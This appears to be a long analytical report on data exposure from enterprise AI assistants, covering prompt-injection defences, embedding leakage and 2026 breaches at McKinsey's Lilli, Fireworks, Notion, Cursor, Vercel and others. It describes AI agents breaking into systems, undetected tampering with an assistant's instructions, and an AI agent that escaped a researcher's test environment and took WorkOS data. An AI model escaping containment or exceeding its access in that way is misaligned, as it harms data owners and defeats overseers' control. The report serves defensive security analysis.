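CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind, works out the steps of a task from the user's request before it reads any outside text, so that nothing in an email can add a step. Bhatt and colleagues object that this doesn't help when the legitimate task already combines confidential files with an outside recipient, as drafting a reply often does. CaMeL also applies policies about where data may go, but in their view an attacker can get around these by having the information hidden in harmless-looking text. Their own rule avoids the problem by keeping the confidential passage away from the model, but this makes the assistant less useful, as Ana found with Tarn's property manager.

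Agents with memory that lasts between requests create another risk. Text that an agent reads and saves in its notes on Monday may influence how it handles an unrelated request on Thursday. *SPA* (2026) extends the planning approach to such agents. The system writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and whatever it saves keeps its labels, so Monday's outside text is still treated as outside text on Thursday. In tests, strong enforcement made the agents less useful.

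Labelling itself causes part of that loss. A summary of several documents should be open only to people who are allowed to read all of them. If a colleague has a 95 percent chance of being allowed to open each document, and the permissions are independent, the chance of being allowed to see a summary is 60 percent for ten documents and 21 percent for 30. After a few rounds of summarising summaries, almost nobody is allowed to read the result. A person or a machine then has to judge when a summary is general enough to release, and the labels were meant to replace that kind of judgement.

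A firm that has the choice can use both approaches. Filters reduce the number of injections that reach the model, and a control on destinations limits the damage from those that get through. The control matters more for an assistant that can send messages or publish files. An assistant that can only show Ana text on her own screen has fewer ways to pass data on, though EchoLeak showed that a product may have more of them than its maker realised.

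### What the index gives away

People who never see a document can also learn about its contents from the index. Embeddings are lists of numbers, but anyone who steals a file of them and has access to the same embedding model can use it to test guesses. They can write a guess such as "Tarn Foods plans to close its Leeds warehouse", convert it into an embedding and see how close it is to each entry. A very close match suggests that a document says something similar. An attacker can also train a model to turn embeddings back into approximate text, which works better for short passages, such as the chunks in an index, than for long ones.

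Most indexes store the text of each chunk beside its embedding, so someone who steals the whole index can just read the text. Embeddings matter by themselves when a firm keeps the text in-house and lets an outside company store only the embeddings, believing that they reveal nothing. It is prudent to give embeddings the same protection as the documents.

Shared search statistics can reveal something even to an employee whose permissions work perfectly. Keyword search gives rare words more weight than common ones. In a widely used formula, the weight of a word that appears in $n$ of $N$ documents is

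$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right)$$

Say the firm uses the code name "Heron" for a takeover, and Ben can open one memo that mentions it. If that memo is the only one among 1.2 million documents, the search software gives the word a weight of 13.6. If 400 documents that Ben can't open also mention Heron, the weight is 8.0, so the score of his own memo depends on how many hidden documents there are. Most products hide the scores, but a change in the order of the results can roughly indicate the number. Displaying "about 400 results" above a list of one would reveal it much more plainly. Counting only the documents that each person may open solves the problem, but it requires extra work for every search or separate statistics for each group.

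Researchers have paid more attention to what people can extract by asking questions. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 16 cover extracting private content from a document collection. Some attacks aim to reveal whether a particular document is in the collection, which can itself be secret. If Ben learned that the collection contained a Tarn Foods takeover file, he would have most of the information he wanted. Other attacks target a chosen record, or aim to recover as much of the collection as possible through many questions, each adapted to the previous answers.

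These papers matter less for a firm with strict permission-aware retrieval than their number suggests. The survey defines protected content as material that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a set policy allows. In the example firm, Ben's questions reach only documents he may open and could copy by hand. The danger is greater where a firm deliberately lets its assistant use files the user may not open to give general answers, such as average pay calculated from individual salaries. The firm then relies on the model not to reveal the details, and repeated questions may extract them.

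## What did the break-in at McKinsey's assistant expose?

An intruder who gets into the database behind an assistant can read the stored text directly, without going through the model. An AI agent run by CodeWall, a company that sells security testing, got into the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, on 28 February 2026. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and change the whole working database within two hours.

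McKinsey built a first version of Lilli in one week in March 2023. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* describes how the firm gradually opened it to staff between July and October. Jacky Wright, then the firm's technology chief, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey had put all its knowledge into Lilli's index.

By June 2025, consultants were using Lilli to draft proposals and make slides as well as to look things up, and more than 75 percent of staff used it every month (El Chmouri, 2025, *McKinsey leans on AI to make PowerPoints faster, draft proposals*). Staff also had ChatGPT and similar tools, but Lilli was the only one into which they could enter confidential client data. This rule sensibly keeps clients' secrets out of outside products, but it also means that the most sensitive things consultants type into any AI tool end up in one place.

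### From entry to publication in nine days

Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, had asked a model for prominent organisations with published rules for people who find security flaws, and it suggested McKinsey. The agent got in through an old, well-known web flaw in a part of Lilli that required no login. Price told The Stack that the attack cost about $20 in AI usage, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

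CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The firm's head of security replied the next day, and McKinsey closed the parts of the system that had not required a login and took its development environment offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. On 11 March, McKinsey said in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that it had fixed the flaw within hours. It added that an investigation with an outside forensics company had found no evidence that CodeWall, or anyone else without authorisation, had accessed client data or confidential client information.

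Price had a commercial reason to make the discovery sound large. He told the Financial Times that he was CodeWall's only employee, and his post ends with an appeal for customers. He also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, he is unlikely to have made up the whole story, although McKinsey has not confirmed his figures.

### What CodeWall could reach

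CodeWall's list covers three of the four things that accumulate in an assistant: documents, logs and control over answers. It includes user accounts but no access tokens for McKinsey's other systems.

| Kind of concentration | What CodeWall says it could reach | Did it exist before Lilli? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 3.68 million chunks, and records of 728,000 files | Many of the originals did, but not this copy |
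| Access | 57,000 user accounts | Staff directories did, but not these accounts |
| Log of use | 46.5 million chat messages, and individual employees' search histories | No |
| Control over answers | 95 sets of standing instructions | No |

The totals are plausible. If each prompt produced one answer, 46.5 million messages over the 32 months since July 2023 would mean about 727,000 prompts a month, which fits McKinsey's earlier figure of more than 500,000 and growing. CodeWall put the searchable collection at more than 100,000 documents, and McKinsey has elsewhere said more than 200,000. At those sizes, 3.68 million chunks would average about 18 to 37 per document.

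There are more accounts than employees. McKinsey had more than 45,000 employees at the end of 2023 and about 40,000 in 2025, so the extra accounts probably belong to people who have left. The 728,000 files are several times the number in the research collection, so consultants probably uploaded or made many of them while working.

CodeWall says it had the names of these files, which can be revealing by themselves. It also lists 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages that passed through outside AI services, but doesn't make clear whether it could open them.

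### Reachable, accessed and taken

CodeWall and McKinsey seem to contradict each other, possibly because they are describing different things. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, distinguishes between the data an intruder could have reached, the data the intruder accessed, and the data the intruder verifiably took. CodeWall's figures mostly concern the first, and McKinsey's statement concerns the second. Kiledjian thinks the flaw was real and serious, but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and that its totals might be records it retrieved or just counts of rows in the database.

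The figures are almost certainly counts of what the database held, rather than of what the agent copied. To copy 46.5 million messages in two hours, the agent would have had to fetch about 6,500 every second, and Kiledjian says this kind of flaw usually yields data slowly. A query can return the number of rows in a table without returning their contents. CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their extent.

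The agent did see some real data, since the post about the break-in describes its reaction to the first genuine employee identifier. An employee identifier isn't client data, so this doesn't conflict with McKinsey's statement. The statement would be harder to reconcile with the agent having read the chats. If one message in ten mentions something confidential about a client, someone who read 50 messages at random would have only a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing all such information. In that case, either the agent read very few messages or McKinsey's records didn't capture what it read, which would weaken the finding of "no evidence" of access.

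CodeWall also had a reason to read little client information, or to say it had read little, because admitting to more would have weakened its legal position. Price argues that McKinsey's published policy on reporting flaws authorised the test, but Kiledjian doubts that such a policy covers listing the contents of a live database.

It is also disputed whether the files themselves were at risk. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, an unnamed person close to McKinsey said that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". McKinsey's public statement doesn't mention this. CodeWall says that the records included a direct download address for each file. If those addresses worked without a login, storing the files separately would not have protected them. Neither company has published a test of these addresses. CodeWall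 told the newspaper that its agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the flaws, so it may not know whether the addresses worked.

Other people could have used the same flaw before CodeWall did. Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, had found no report of this by late September. Kiledjian considers nine days a short time to investigate that question fully, and McKinsey had published its conclusion by the eleventh.

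### Changing what the assistant tells everyone

McKinsey kept Lilli's standing instructions in the same database as the chats, and CodeWall says its agent could have rewritten those instructions with a single command. Choda notes that CodeWall does not say it changed them.

One changed instruction could have affected many answers, since Lilli handled about 115,000 prompts a week. An intruder might add a line telling it to understate the risks of one takeover target. If one prompt in 1,000 touched on that company, about 115 answers a week would be wrong, scattered among consultants who had no reason to compare them. Lilli would otherwise seem to work normally. CodeWall also suggests that an intruder could make Lilli include confidential details in its answers, which consultants might then paste into documents for clients.

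Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, argues in the school's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) that after any break-in, firms should ask whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its past answers. McKinsey's statement covers access to client data but addresses neither question.

CodeWall adds that new instructions could make Lilli ignore its access controls. This would work only if the controls relied on the model following its instructions and not on a separate filter. But D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that an intruder may be able to change the data that such a filter relies on. If the copied permissions and search settings are in the same database as the instructions, a few edits could mark a restricted document as open to everyone, and even a correctly written filter would then let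 it through. Neither CodeWall's nor McKinsey's account of the break-in explains how Lilli enforced permissions.

#### Would anyone have noticed?

CodeWall claims that a changed instruction "leaves no log trail". Programmers normally change an application's code by releasing a new version, which records who changed what and lets colleagues review the change. An edit made directly in the database skips that process and alters no program files, so the usual server monitoring would not detect it.

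Kiledjian calls the claim too absolute. Whether a change leaves a trace depends on whether the firm logs edits to its database, keeps earlier versions of its instructions and looks for unusual activity. He is right in principle, and a program could compare 95 short texts with approved copies every few minutes at almost no cost.

A log alone might not have helped much. Choda explains that the agent's commands ran with the application's own database rights, so a log would probably have attributed the change to Lilli rather than an outsider. Someone would then have had to notice that Lilli had edited an instruction when no developer was making a change. McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli's development* advises developers to measure the effect of new versions of their prompts, which suggests that the firm's own team kept track of versions. McKinsey has not said whether that record would have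 revealed an edit made without the developers' knowledge.

### An ordinary flaw with a new store behind it

Little about the break-in was specific to AI. D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo sells tools for testing AI systems, describes it as a familiar chain of web security failures and says the AI-specific part was how much was exposed. The same flaw in an ordinary workplace search engine could have exposed an index of documents and a list of search terms. In Lilli, it also exposed users' chats and the assistant's instructions.

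The chats may have been a more serious exposure than the documents. In the Hacker News discussion *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that the research collection was "highly sanitized", with no client names or real numbers, but that the chats would let a reader work out nearly every project then under way. Nobody can check who wrote this, so it is weak evidence, though it fits the rule that Lilli was the only AI tool into which staff could put confidential client data.

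Consultants pasted some passages into Lilli from client files and emails, but most of their questions existed nowhere else. Before Lilli, a consultant wondering whether a client should close a factory would have asked a colleague in person or emailed one or two people. A thief who wanted the same information about every project would have had to break into thousands of mailboxes and read them, while the Lilli database held it in one place, in plain text.

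CodeWall also broke into a platform at the consultancy Bain. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, which it published in April 2026, reports access to 9,989 AI conversations. Some of the users were employees of Bain's clients, asking about each other's companies. One asked how many customers a named company had lost to another. A rival who read that question would learn what worried the person who asked it, even without seeing the answer. Bain fixed the flaws within two days of hearing about them.

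The problem also affects other kinds of businesses and customer-facing assistants. Iwry compares Lilli with Sears Home Services, an American repair business, where a researcher found databases without passwords that held 3.7 million transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI systems and 1.4 million audio recordings. Some recordings had continued after the call ended and picked up sounds from customers' homes. Companies often log every conversation to check quality or train models, and the log grows even if nobody uses it.

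Unlike the research collection, a chat history loses most of its usefulness to the firm within months, so McKinsey could have kept much less of it. At the average rate implied by CodeWall's total, 90 days of chats would come to about 4.4 million messages, less than a tenth of what the database held, though the true number would be somewhat higher because use was growing. These recent messages would also be the most damaging, because they concern current projects, so deleting the older ones would reduce the harm by less than nine-tenths.

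The Lilli case is weaker evidence of the danger of connecting many systems to one assistant, because CodeWall doesn't report reaching McKinsey's mail, personnel records or billing system. Everything it listed was either stored in Lilli or linked to it.

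## What happens when an AI supplier with access to company data is breached?

McKinsey built Lilli for its own staff. Most firms buy their assistant or pay another company to run the model behind it. The supplier then holds some of the firm's data or the means to reach it, such as access tokens for connected systems, transcripts of what staff typed, or files sent for processing. A supplier with 500 customers holds this for all 500, often in one place, so an intruder who gets in there doesn't have to break into any of the customers' own systems.

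Sharing a supplier affects 500 firms in the same way that pooling affected the example firm's 12 stores. If the yearly chance of a break-in is 2 percent, an average of about ten firms a year lose data whether the 500 run separate assistants or share one. With a shared supplier, however, all 500 lose data at the same time, about once in 50 years.

A firm's risk grows with the number of suppliers it connects. If each supplier holds a token for the firm's data and has a 2 percent yearly chance of losing it, the yearly chance of at least one loss is 18 percent with 10 suppliers and 33 percent with 20. The damage from a loss depends on what the token allows.

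Misuse of a stolen token is hard to notice. The token represents a completed sign-in, so a thief can use it without entering a password, and the requests appear in the customer's logs under the supplier's name. Suppose the example firm's assistant normally fetches 10,000 new or changed documents a day. A thief who uses the same token to take 2,000 a day raises the traffic by a fifth and has 50,000 documents after 25 days. The firm could catch this by checking which network address the requests come from, or by noticing that the assistant is suddenly rereading old contracts, but it would have to set up those checks for a program it already trusted.

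### Tokens stored by sales software

Drift, a chat tool for company websites sold by the software company Salesloft, can connect to a customer's email and to Salesforce, a widely used sales database. After an intruder gained access to Drift's connections in 2025, the search software company Elastic checked its own exposure. It found that the intruder had not affected its Salesforce data but may have had read-only access, through Drift's email connection, to mail arriving in one inbox. Elastic scanned that inbox, found a small number of messages containing credentials that might still have worked, and warned the customers who had sent them. The intruder could have run the same scan, so even read-only access to one mailbox can expose passwords that people have sent by email.

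The Elastic case involved one customer and one exposed inbox. A breach at Klue, a Vancouver company that gathers market intelligence for sales teams, shows more fully how intruders can use stored tokens. Klue noticed the intruder on 12 June 2026. According to the explanation reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026), the intruder used an old credential to obtain the OAuth tokens that Klue held for its customers (OAuth is the usual standard for issuing access tokens). The intruder then used the tokens to read the customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. Huntress, a security company among the victims, thinks Klue created the credential to test a connection to another product, then abandoned the project and left the credential active.

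The other victims included Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf, which also sell security products. Their defences made little difference because the intruder used working tokens for a connection that these companies had approved. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales correspondence, but no passwords or payment card data. John Snyder, whose company Net Friends uses Huntress, told Millward that the stolen data looked like ordinary sales records and was fairly unimportant. That may be right for a software company, but at the example firm the same kind of database would show which companies had enquired about selling themselves.

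According to Klue's investigation, the intruder does not appear to have accessed the content that customers stored in Klue. The exposure came from Klue's access to customers' other systems, which a customer would have missed if it had reviewed only its data in Klue. A review of a supplier whose assistant queries each system live would have the same gap if it covered only stored data.

Klue revoked the tokens and disabled the connections that might be affected, and Salesforce cut its own link to Klue's application. These steps ended the intruder's access but could not recover the data already copied. On 16 June Huntress's staff began receiving emails, apparently from the intruder, saying that someone had downloaded their data.

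### One employee's "Allow All"

Unlike Klue's customers, who had chosen to use Klue, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, was not a customer of the supplier that exposed it.

That supplier was Context, also known as Context.ai. In June 2025 it released an office suite for individual users, with AI agents that built presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could act in the user's other applications. According to Context's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. This gave Context's product a token for Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's mail, document and calendar package for companies.

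In March 2026 Context found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the whole environment, which also ended the consumer product. The intruder had probably copied tokens before the shutdown, and a copied token works from any computer until it expires or someone cancels it. In April, Context concluded from information Vercel provided that the intruder had used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. On 19 April, Vercel (2026) disclosed that someone had gained access to some of its internal systems and that this had affected a limited subset of its customers.

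Some of those customers, such as AI Stats, have customers of their own, and AI Stats' users had probably never heard of Context. After Vercel's announcement, AI Stats replaced its internal secrets and advised its users to replace their keys too (*Security Notice*, 2026). By 21 April, it had found no evidence that anyone had reached their data.

Context says that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Context has an interest in sharing the blame, but the point is fair. A company can limit the access its employees can grant to outside programs, and Vercel's limits seem to have blocked very little.

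If each of the example firm's 1,000 employees has a 0.5 percent chance per year of connecting some new AI tool to a work account with full permissions, the firm should expect five such connections a year, and the chance of having none is $0.995^{1000}$, or 0.7 percent. Ana might try a slide-making tool once, dislike it and forget about it. Her account can open 80,000 documents, and the tool's maker may still have a token that gives access to them. The firm has never reviewed the maker's security and doesn't know its name. The firm also isn't a customer, so the maker may not think to warn it after a breach. Context's first round of warnings in March went to a customer, and Vercel wasn't a customer.

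A firm can close this gap by requiring an administrator's approval before anyone connects an outside program to a work account. But if approval takes three weeks, some staff will paste documents into the tool by hand, which exposes fewer documents but leaves no record of which ones.

### Transcripts and files kept by Fireworks

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reconstruction from the companies' notices, reports that the intruder had reached the settings that a limited number of customers used for evaluation jobs, and that those settings contained keys and tokens. Fireworks said at the time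 that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets.

On 24 October the intruder got in again, this time through an outside company that hosted Fireworks's development machines. On 9 November Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and parts of trained models. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models. As of mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how its credentials first leaked.

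Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident to Fireworks. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The damage differed because the three companies had given Fireworks different things.

Uber had set up a cloud storage area for the supplier and put driver's licence data in it. On 7 October someone used the supplier's valid credentials to read that data without triggering Uber's alerts. Uber learned of the theft from the supplier two days later and cut the data connections. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, reports that state filings listed nearly 7,900 people by 15 November. The separate storage area probably kept the number down, since the credentials gave access to that area and not to Uber's main systems. It did not help Uber detect the theft, because alerts that look for unfamiliar accounts will ignore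 someone using valid credentials.

#### From a read-only key to further systems

Cursor, which makes a coding tool with AI agents, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area of "traces", or records of past agent sessions, for use in training models. The key allowed only reading, and only from that area, so on paper the damage it could do if misused was small.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, a few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the intruder used them to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. There the intruder found archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some users' conversations with agents, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team. The intruder then used one of the stolen credentials to plant a tampered copy of another company's coding extension where Cursor's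 users would download it. It stayed up for about 11 hours on 29 October, and up to 5,000 people may have received it.

The shares were tiny. Cursor says the traces came from fewer than 0.05 percent of users, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of customers had credentials exposed. Tiny shares of a large collection can still be enough. Suppose one trace in 100 contains a credential and the software that removes them catches 99 percent. One trace in 10,000 then still has a credential in it, and in a set of 30,000 traces the chance that at least one slipped through is

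$$1 - 0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

The reach of a key therefore depends on the contents of the files it opens as well as on its permissions. Documents and chats at ordinary firms contain passwords too, as Elastic found in its inbox.

Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder. The company deactivated the key, moved its work away from Fireworks and replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were exposed. It also temporarily switched off some of its own services, which disrupted features for customers. Where it could, it restricted suppliers' credentials to work only from the expected network location, which would make a copied key much less useful. It last saw activity from the intruder on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

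#### Chats that the supplier had promised not to keep

Notion's case is the closest to an internal assistant. Notion makes an online workspace for notes and documents, with an assistant called Notion AI. It used Fireworks to sort chats with the assistant into categories for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand their use of AI. Notion determined that the incident may have affected less than 1 percent of its workspaces. The exposed chats contained what users typed and what the model answered, but not the results of tool calls, which are the raw material the assistant fetched from elsewhere.

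Notion described the chats as "unattributable", with no label for the writer or the workspace. The later wording in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) is that most of them were, so some apparently could be traced. Missing labels give limited protection anyway, because a chat may itself contain a customer's name, a draft contract or a password, as *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out. If Ana had asked Notion AI to draft a letter ending Tarn Foods' warehouse lease, the text alone would tell a thief whose lease it was. A week after its first messages to customers, Notion also reported exposed keys for third-party services, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

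Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to retain no data, but Notion learned during the investigation that Fireworks had kept some from the services Notion used. Fireworks said in an update that its main service for running models retains nothing by default and that the incident didn't affect that service. As Cornelißen notes, the update doesn't mention Notion. Both companies' accounts could be true if Notion's work ran under non-default settings. A customer can't see whether a supplier has deleted its data, and usually finds out when the data is stolen.

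Notion's promise of zero retention to its enterprise customers also had a gap. It covers requests sent to model suppliers, but not chat history or Insights, which require Notion to store the chats. Both companies may have described their promises accurately to their customers' lawyers, but a user could still reasonably have believed that nobody was keeping the chat.

On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that someone had accessed a small dataset, which Notion understood to be synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection on the 3rd and had Fireworks delete everything, which stopped further loss but couldn't remove any copies already stolen. Fireworks raised the possibility of customer data on the 6th and confirmed it on the 8th, and Notion wrote to the affected customers on the 9th. If the theft happened in the second intrusion, on 24 October, they learned of it 16 days later. Cornelißen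 adds that under EU law, a customer whose chats contained personal data then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator. An organisation could therefore face a legal deadline because of a breach at a company it had never dealt with.

### Would separate business software have exposed as much?

These suppliers all connected to somebody else's data, but a firm that keeps its business systems apart can also be breached. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, tested that kind of arrangement at the AI company Anthropic. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in ordinary business software made by other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026)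 lists sales, personnel and IT systems among those they reached.

Cathedral's and Anthropic's accounts agree on the main facts but differ on their importance. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives both. Cathedral says its agents worked under Anthropic's programme for rewarding people who find flaws, and got in within 12 hours. It says they reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced AI models. Cathedral called this evidence of a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences of the most important American technology companies. It said it had kept its access to the data to an absolute minimum.

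Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The exposed systems held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with its models, model weights or code for its AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the flawed software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He considered the findings significant and thought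 Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said the risk from connected applications was a problem for companies generally.

The exposed data was similar in variety to what a thief might get from a central assistant: pay, meetings, sales contacts and private discussions. Nobody has published how many records were exposed, so the amounts can't be compared. The systems were also less separate than they looked, because business applications are often connected and a flaw in one can give access to another. This is another reason, besides shared logins, to doubt that break-ins at a firm's 12 stores are independent.

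Separate logins delay attackers with AI agents much less than they delay people, which makes separation a weaker defence than it used to be. A human intruder who needed a week for each system would take 12 weeks to work through 12 stores, and might well get caught. If Cathedral's agents took 12 hours for three systems, they would need about two days for 12 at the same pace, though this is a crude extrapolation.

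WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software, had an internal tool for its sales staff that gathered data from the sales database, the support system and the channels where staff talked to customers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) doesn't describe this tool as an AI assistant, but the tool pooled customer data in the same way. By mistake it was open to the internet, and it accepted an easily guessed credential meant only for developers' own computers. An intruder first got in on 25 October and took records in bulk on the 30th. WorkOS found out when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems. It then closed public access and replaced the credentials for the connected services.

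The exposed material included contact details and customer histories. According to WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), it also included summaries and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher came forward and told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. The agent needed only one weak credential to read material from several systems, and the tool would have been just as poorly protected against a person.

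Backup software is perhaps the plainest comparison with an assistant, since it also needs to read nearly everything. In October 2026 attackers used one compromised credential from ConnectWise's cloud backup service to sign in to 173 Microsoft 365 tenants (The Hacker News, *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365*, 2026). A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared system. The separation did not protect these 173 tenants because the backup service had permission to enter each of them.

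### Which breaches depended on AI

The intruders used forgotten or stolen credentials, flawed business software and a tool left open to the internet. Any connected software can have those faults, and none of the companies described a way in that was specific to AI products. It is hard to see what AI features added to the damage in the breaches of Drift, Klue, ConnectWise and Anthropic's business systems. Uber's data was in a file store shared with a supplier, and the same breach could have happened with a supplier that had nothing to do with AI.

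AI affected what there was to steal at Notion and Cursor. Without an assistant there would have been no chats for Insights to sort, and without coding agents no traces containing credentials. AI played a partial role in the Vercel case. Stolen tokens are an old problem, and one from a calendar add-on would have exposed only a calendar. But an agent that is supposed to act across all of someone's applications gives its maker a reason to request access to all of them, and the user a reason to agree.

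| Case | What the breached company or tool held | What the intruder reached | Did it depend on AI features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 (Elastic's part) | Connections to customers' mail and sales data | Possibly one inbox, with a few credentials in it | No |
| Context and Vercel, March–April 2026 | Tokens of individual users, one with "Allow All" | Vercel's Google Workspace and some internal systems | Partly: the agent feature gave a reason for broad access |
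| Klue, June 2026 | Customers' tokens | Customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms | No |
| Fireworks and Uber, October 2026 | Credentials for a storage area | Licence data of nearly 7,900 people | No |
| Fireworks and Cursor, October 2026 | A read-only key to agent traces | Traces, then staff tools, support emails and a download cache | Yes, for the traces that started it |
| Fireworks and Notion, October–November 2026 | Chat transcripts | Chats from under 1 percent of workspaces | Yes |
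| ConnectWise, October 2026 | A backup service's credential | Sign-ins to 173 Microsoft 365 tenants | No |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Pooled sales, support and customer messages | Records in bulk from all of these | No, though the intruder was an AI agent |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Separate business systems | Limited parts of sales, personnel and IT systems | No, though the intruders were AI agents |

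## Can clients' data be kept apart, or kept out altogether?

Tarn Foods can ask the example firm to keep its documents away from people at the firm who work for Tarn's competitors, or to keep them out of the assistant completely. Firms were promising the first of these long before AI assistants existed. Tarn has no say in which assistant the firm buys, and it can't inspect the assistant's suppliers.

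Their reasons differ by profession. Lawyers owe each client confidentiality and loyalty, so a firm advising two rivals may have to show that the lawyers on one side can't see the other side's papers. A bank's takeover department knows things that its traders could illegally profit from. Auditors see the unpublished accounts of competing companies, and their professional codes require them to keep what they learn confidential. Consultancies rely mainly on contracts, which may also stop a consultant from moving straight from one client to its competitor.

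Firms usually keep clients' data apart with an ethical wall, which stops people working for one client from seeing another client's information. When a law firm takes on a new matter (one piece of work for one client), staff check the names in it against existing clients and opponents. If they find a conflict that the firm can manage, they list who may work on the matter and who must not. According to Blockchain.News' *Harvey AI Tackles Legal Industry's Biggest AI Problem*, most of the 200 largest American law firms enforce such lists with conflict-checking software, access controls in the document store, and older measures such as separate floors and restricted email groups. Intapp, which sells wall software, says firms can wall off a whole matter or only its most sensitive documents.

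### How reading one file closes another

The best-known model of such a wall comes from Brewer and Nash's 1989 paper *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, which turned the practice of financial firms into mathematical rules. The rules are meant to stop an analyst from advising a company while knowing its competitor's secrets. In Britain at the time, the Stock Exchange's requirements for these walls had the force of law.

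The model sorts documents into company datasets, one for each client, and groups competing clients into conflict classes. Suppose the example firm advises two banks, Northbank and Southbank, as well as Tarn Foods. The banks form one class and Tarn is in another. A new employee may open anything. If Ana opens a Northbank file, she can still open Tarn's lease, because a food company doesn't compete with a bank, but the system blocks her from Southbank's files. If Ben opens a Southbank file first, the system blocks him from Northbank's files.

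Formally, let $x(d)$ be the conflict class of document $d$ and $y(d)$ the company it concerns. A person may open document $r$ only if, for every document $c$ that the person has already opened,

$$x(c) \neq x(r) \quad \text{or} \quad y(c) = y(r)$$

Access under an ordinary ACL doesn't depend on what Ana has read before, but under this rule it does. Brewer and Nash give the example of a colleague who falls ill. The manager wants someone else to take over the client, but a list of current permissions doesn't show whether the replacement has already read a competitor's file.

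The rule also means that a firm advising five competing banks needs at least five people to cover them, and sometimes more. In one of the paper's examples, five analysts each take a different car maker but all choose the same oil company, so none of them may open the file of that oil company's rival.

#### Leaks through a third client's file

The reading rule doesn't stop indirect leaks. Ana has read Northbank's and Tarn's files, and Ben has read Southbank's and Tarn's. If Ana copies a Northbank paragraph into Tarn's file, Ben can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a second rule that a person may write in one client's file only if they can't read confidential material about any other client.

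This makes the model secure but almost unusable, because a lawyer with two clients couldn't write anything for either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, called the write permission very restricted. Kessler's version relaxes the restriction and adds more walls to block the indirect routes this opens. In the example, once Ana has written in Tarn's file, the system could treat that file as if it conflicted with Southbank's.

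Brewer and Nash exempt sanitised information, meaning material that disguises the client's identity. Anyone may read it, and it may flow anywhere. They assume that a client's identity can be disguised, and much of what firms want from an assistant depends on that assumption.

### An assistant that has read both banks' files

The connector that fills the central index uses one service account to read both Northbank's and Southbank's files. If the assistant counts as a single reader, it violates the model from the start. Strict compliance would require a separate assistant for each bank.

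That reading is probably too severe. A language model that hasn't been trained on the documents keeps nothing after a request, so the firm can treat each request as coming from a new reader who acts for Ana and is bound by what she has already read. Her history has to cover every program she uses. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each combination of user and program as a separate reader, since anyone could then read both banks' files by switching programs. If Ana read Northbank's file in the document store last month, the assistant must refuse to show her Southbank's file today.

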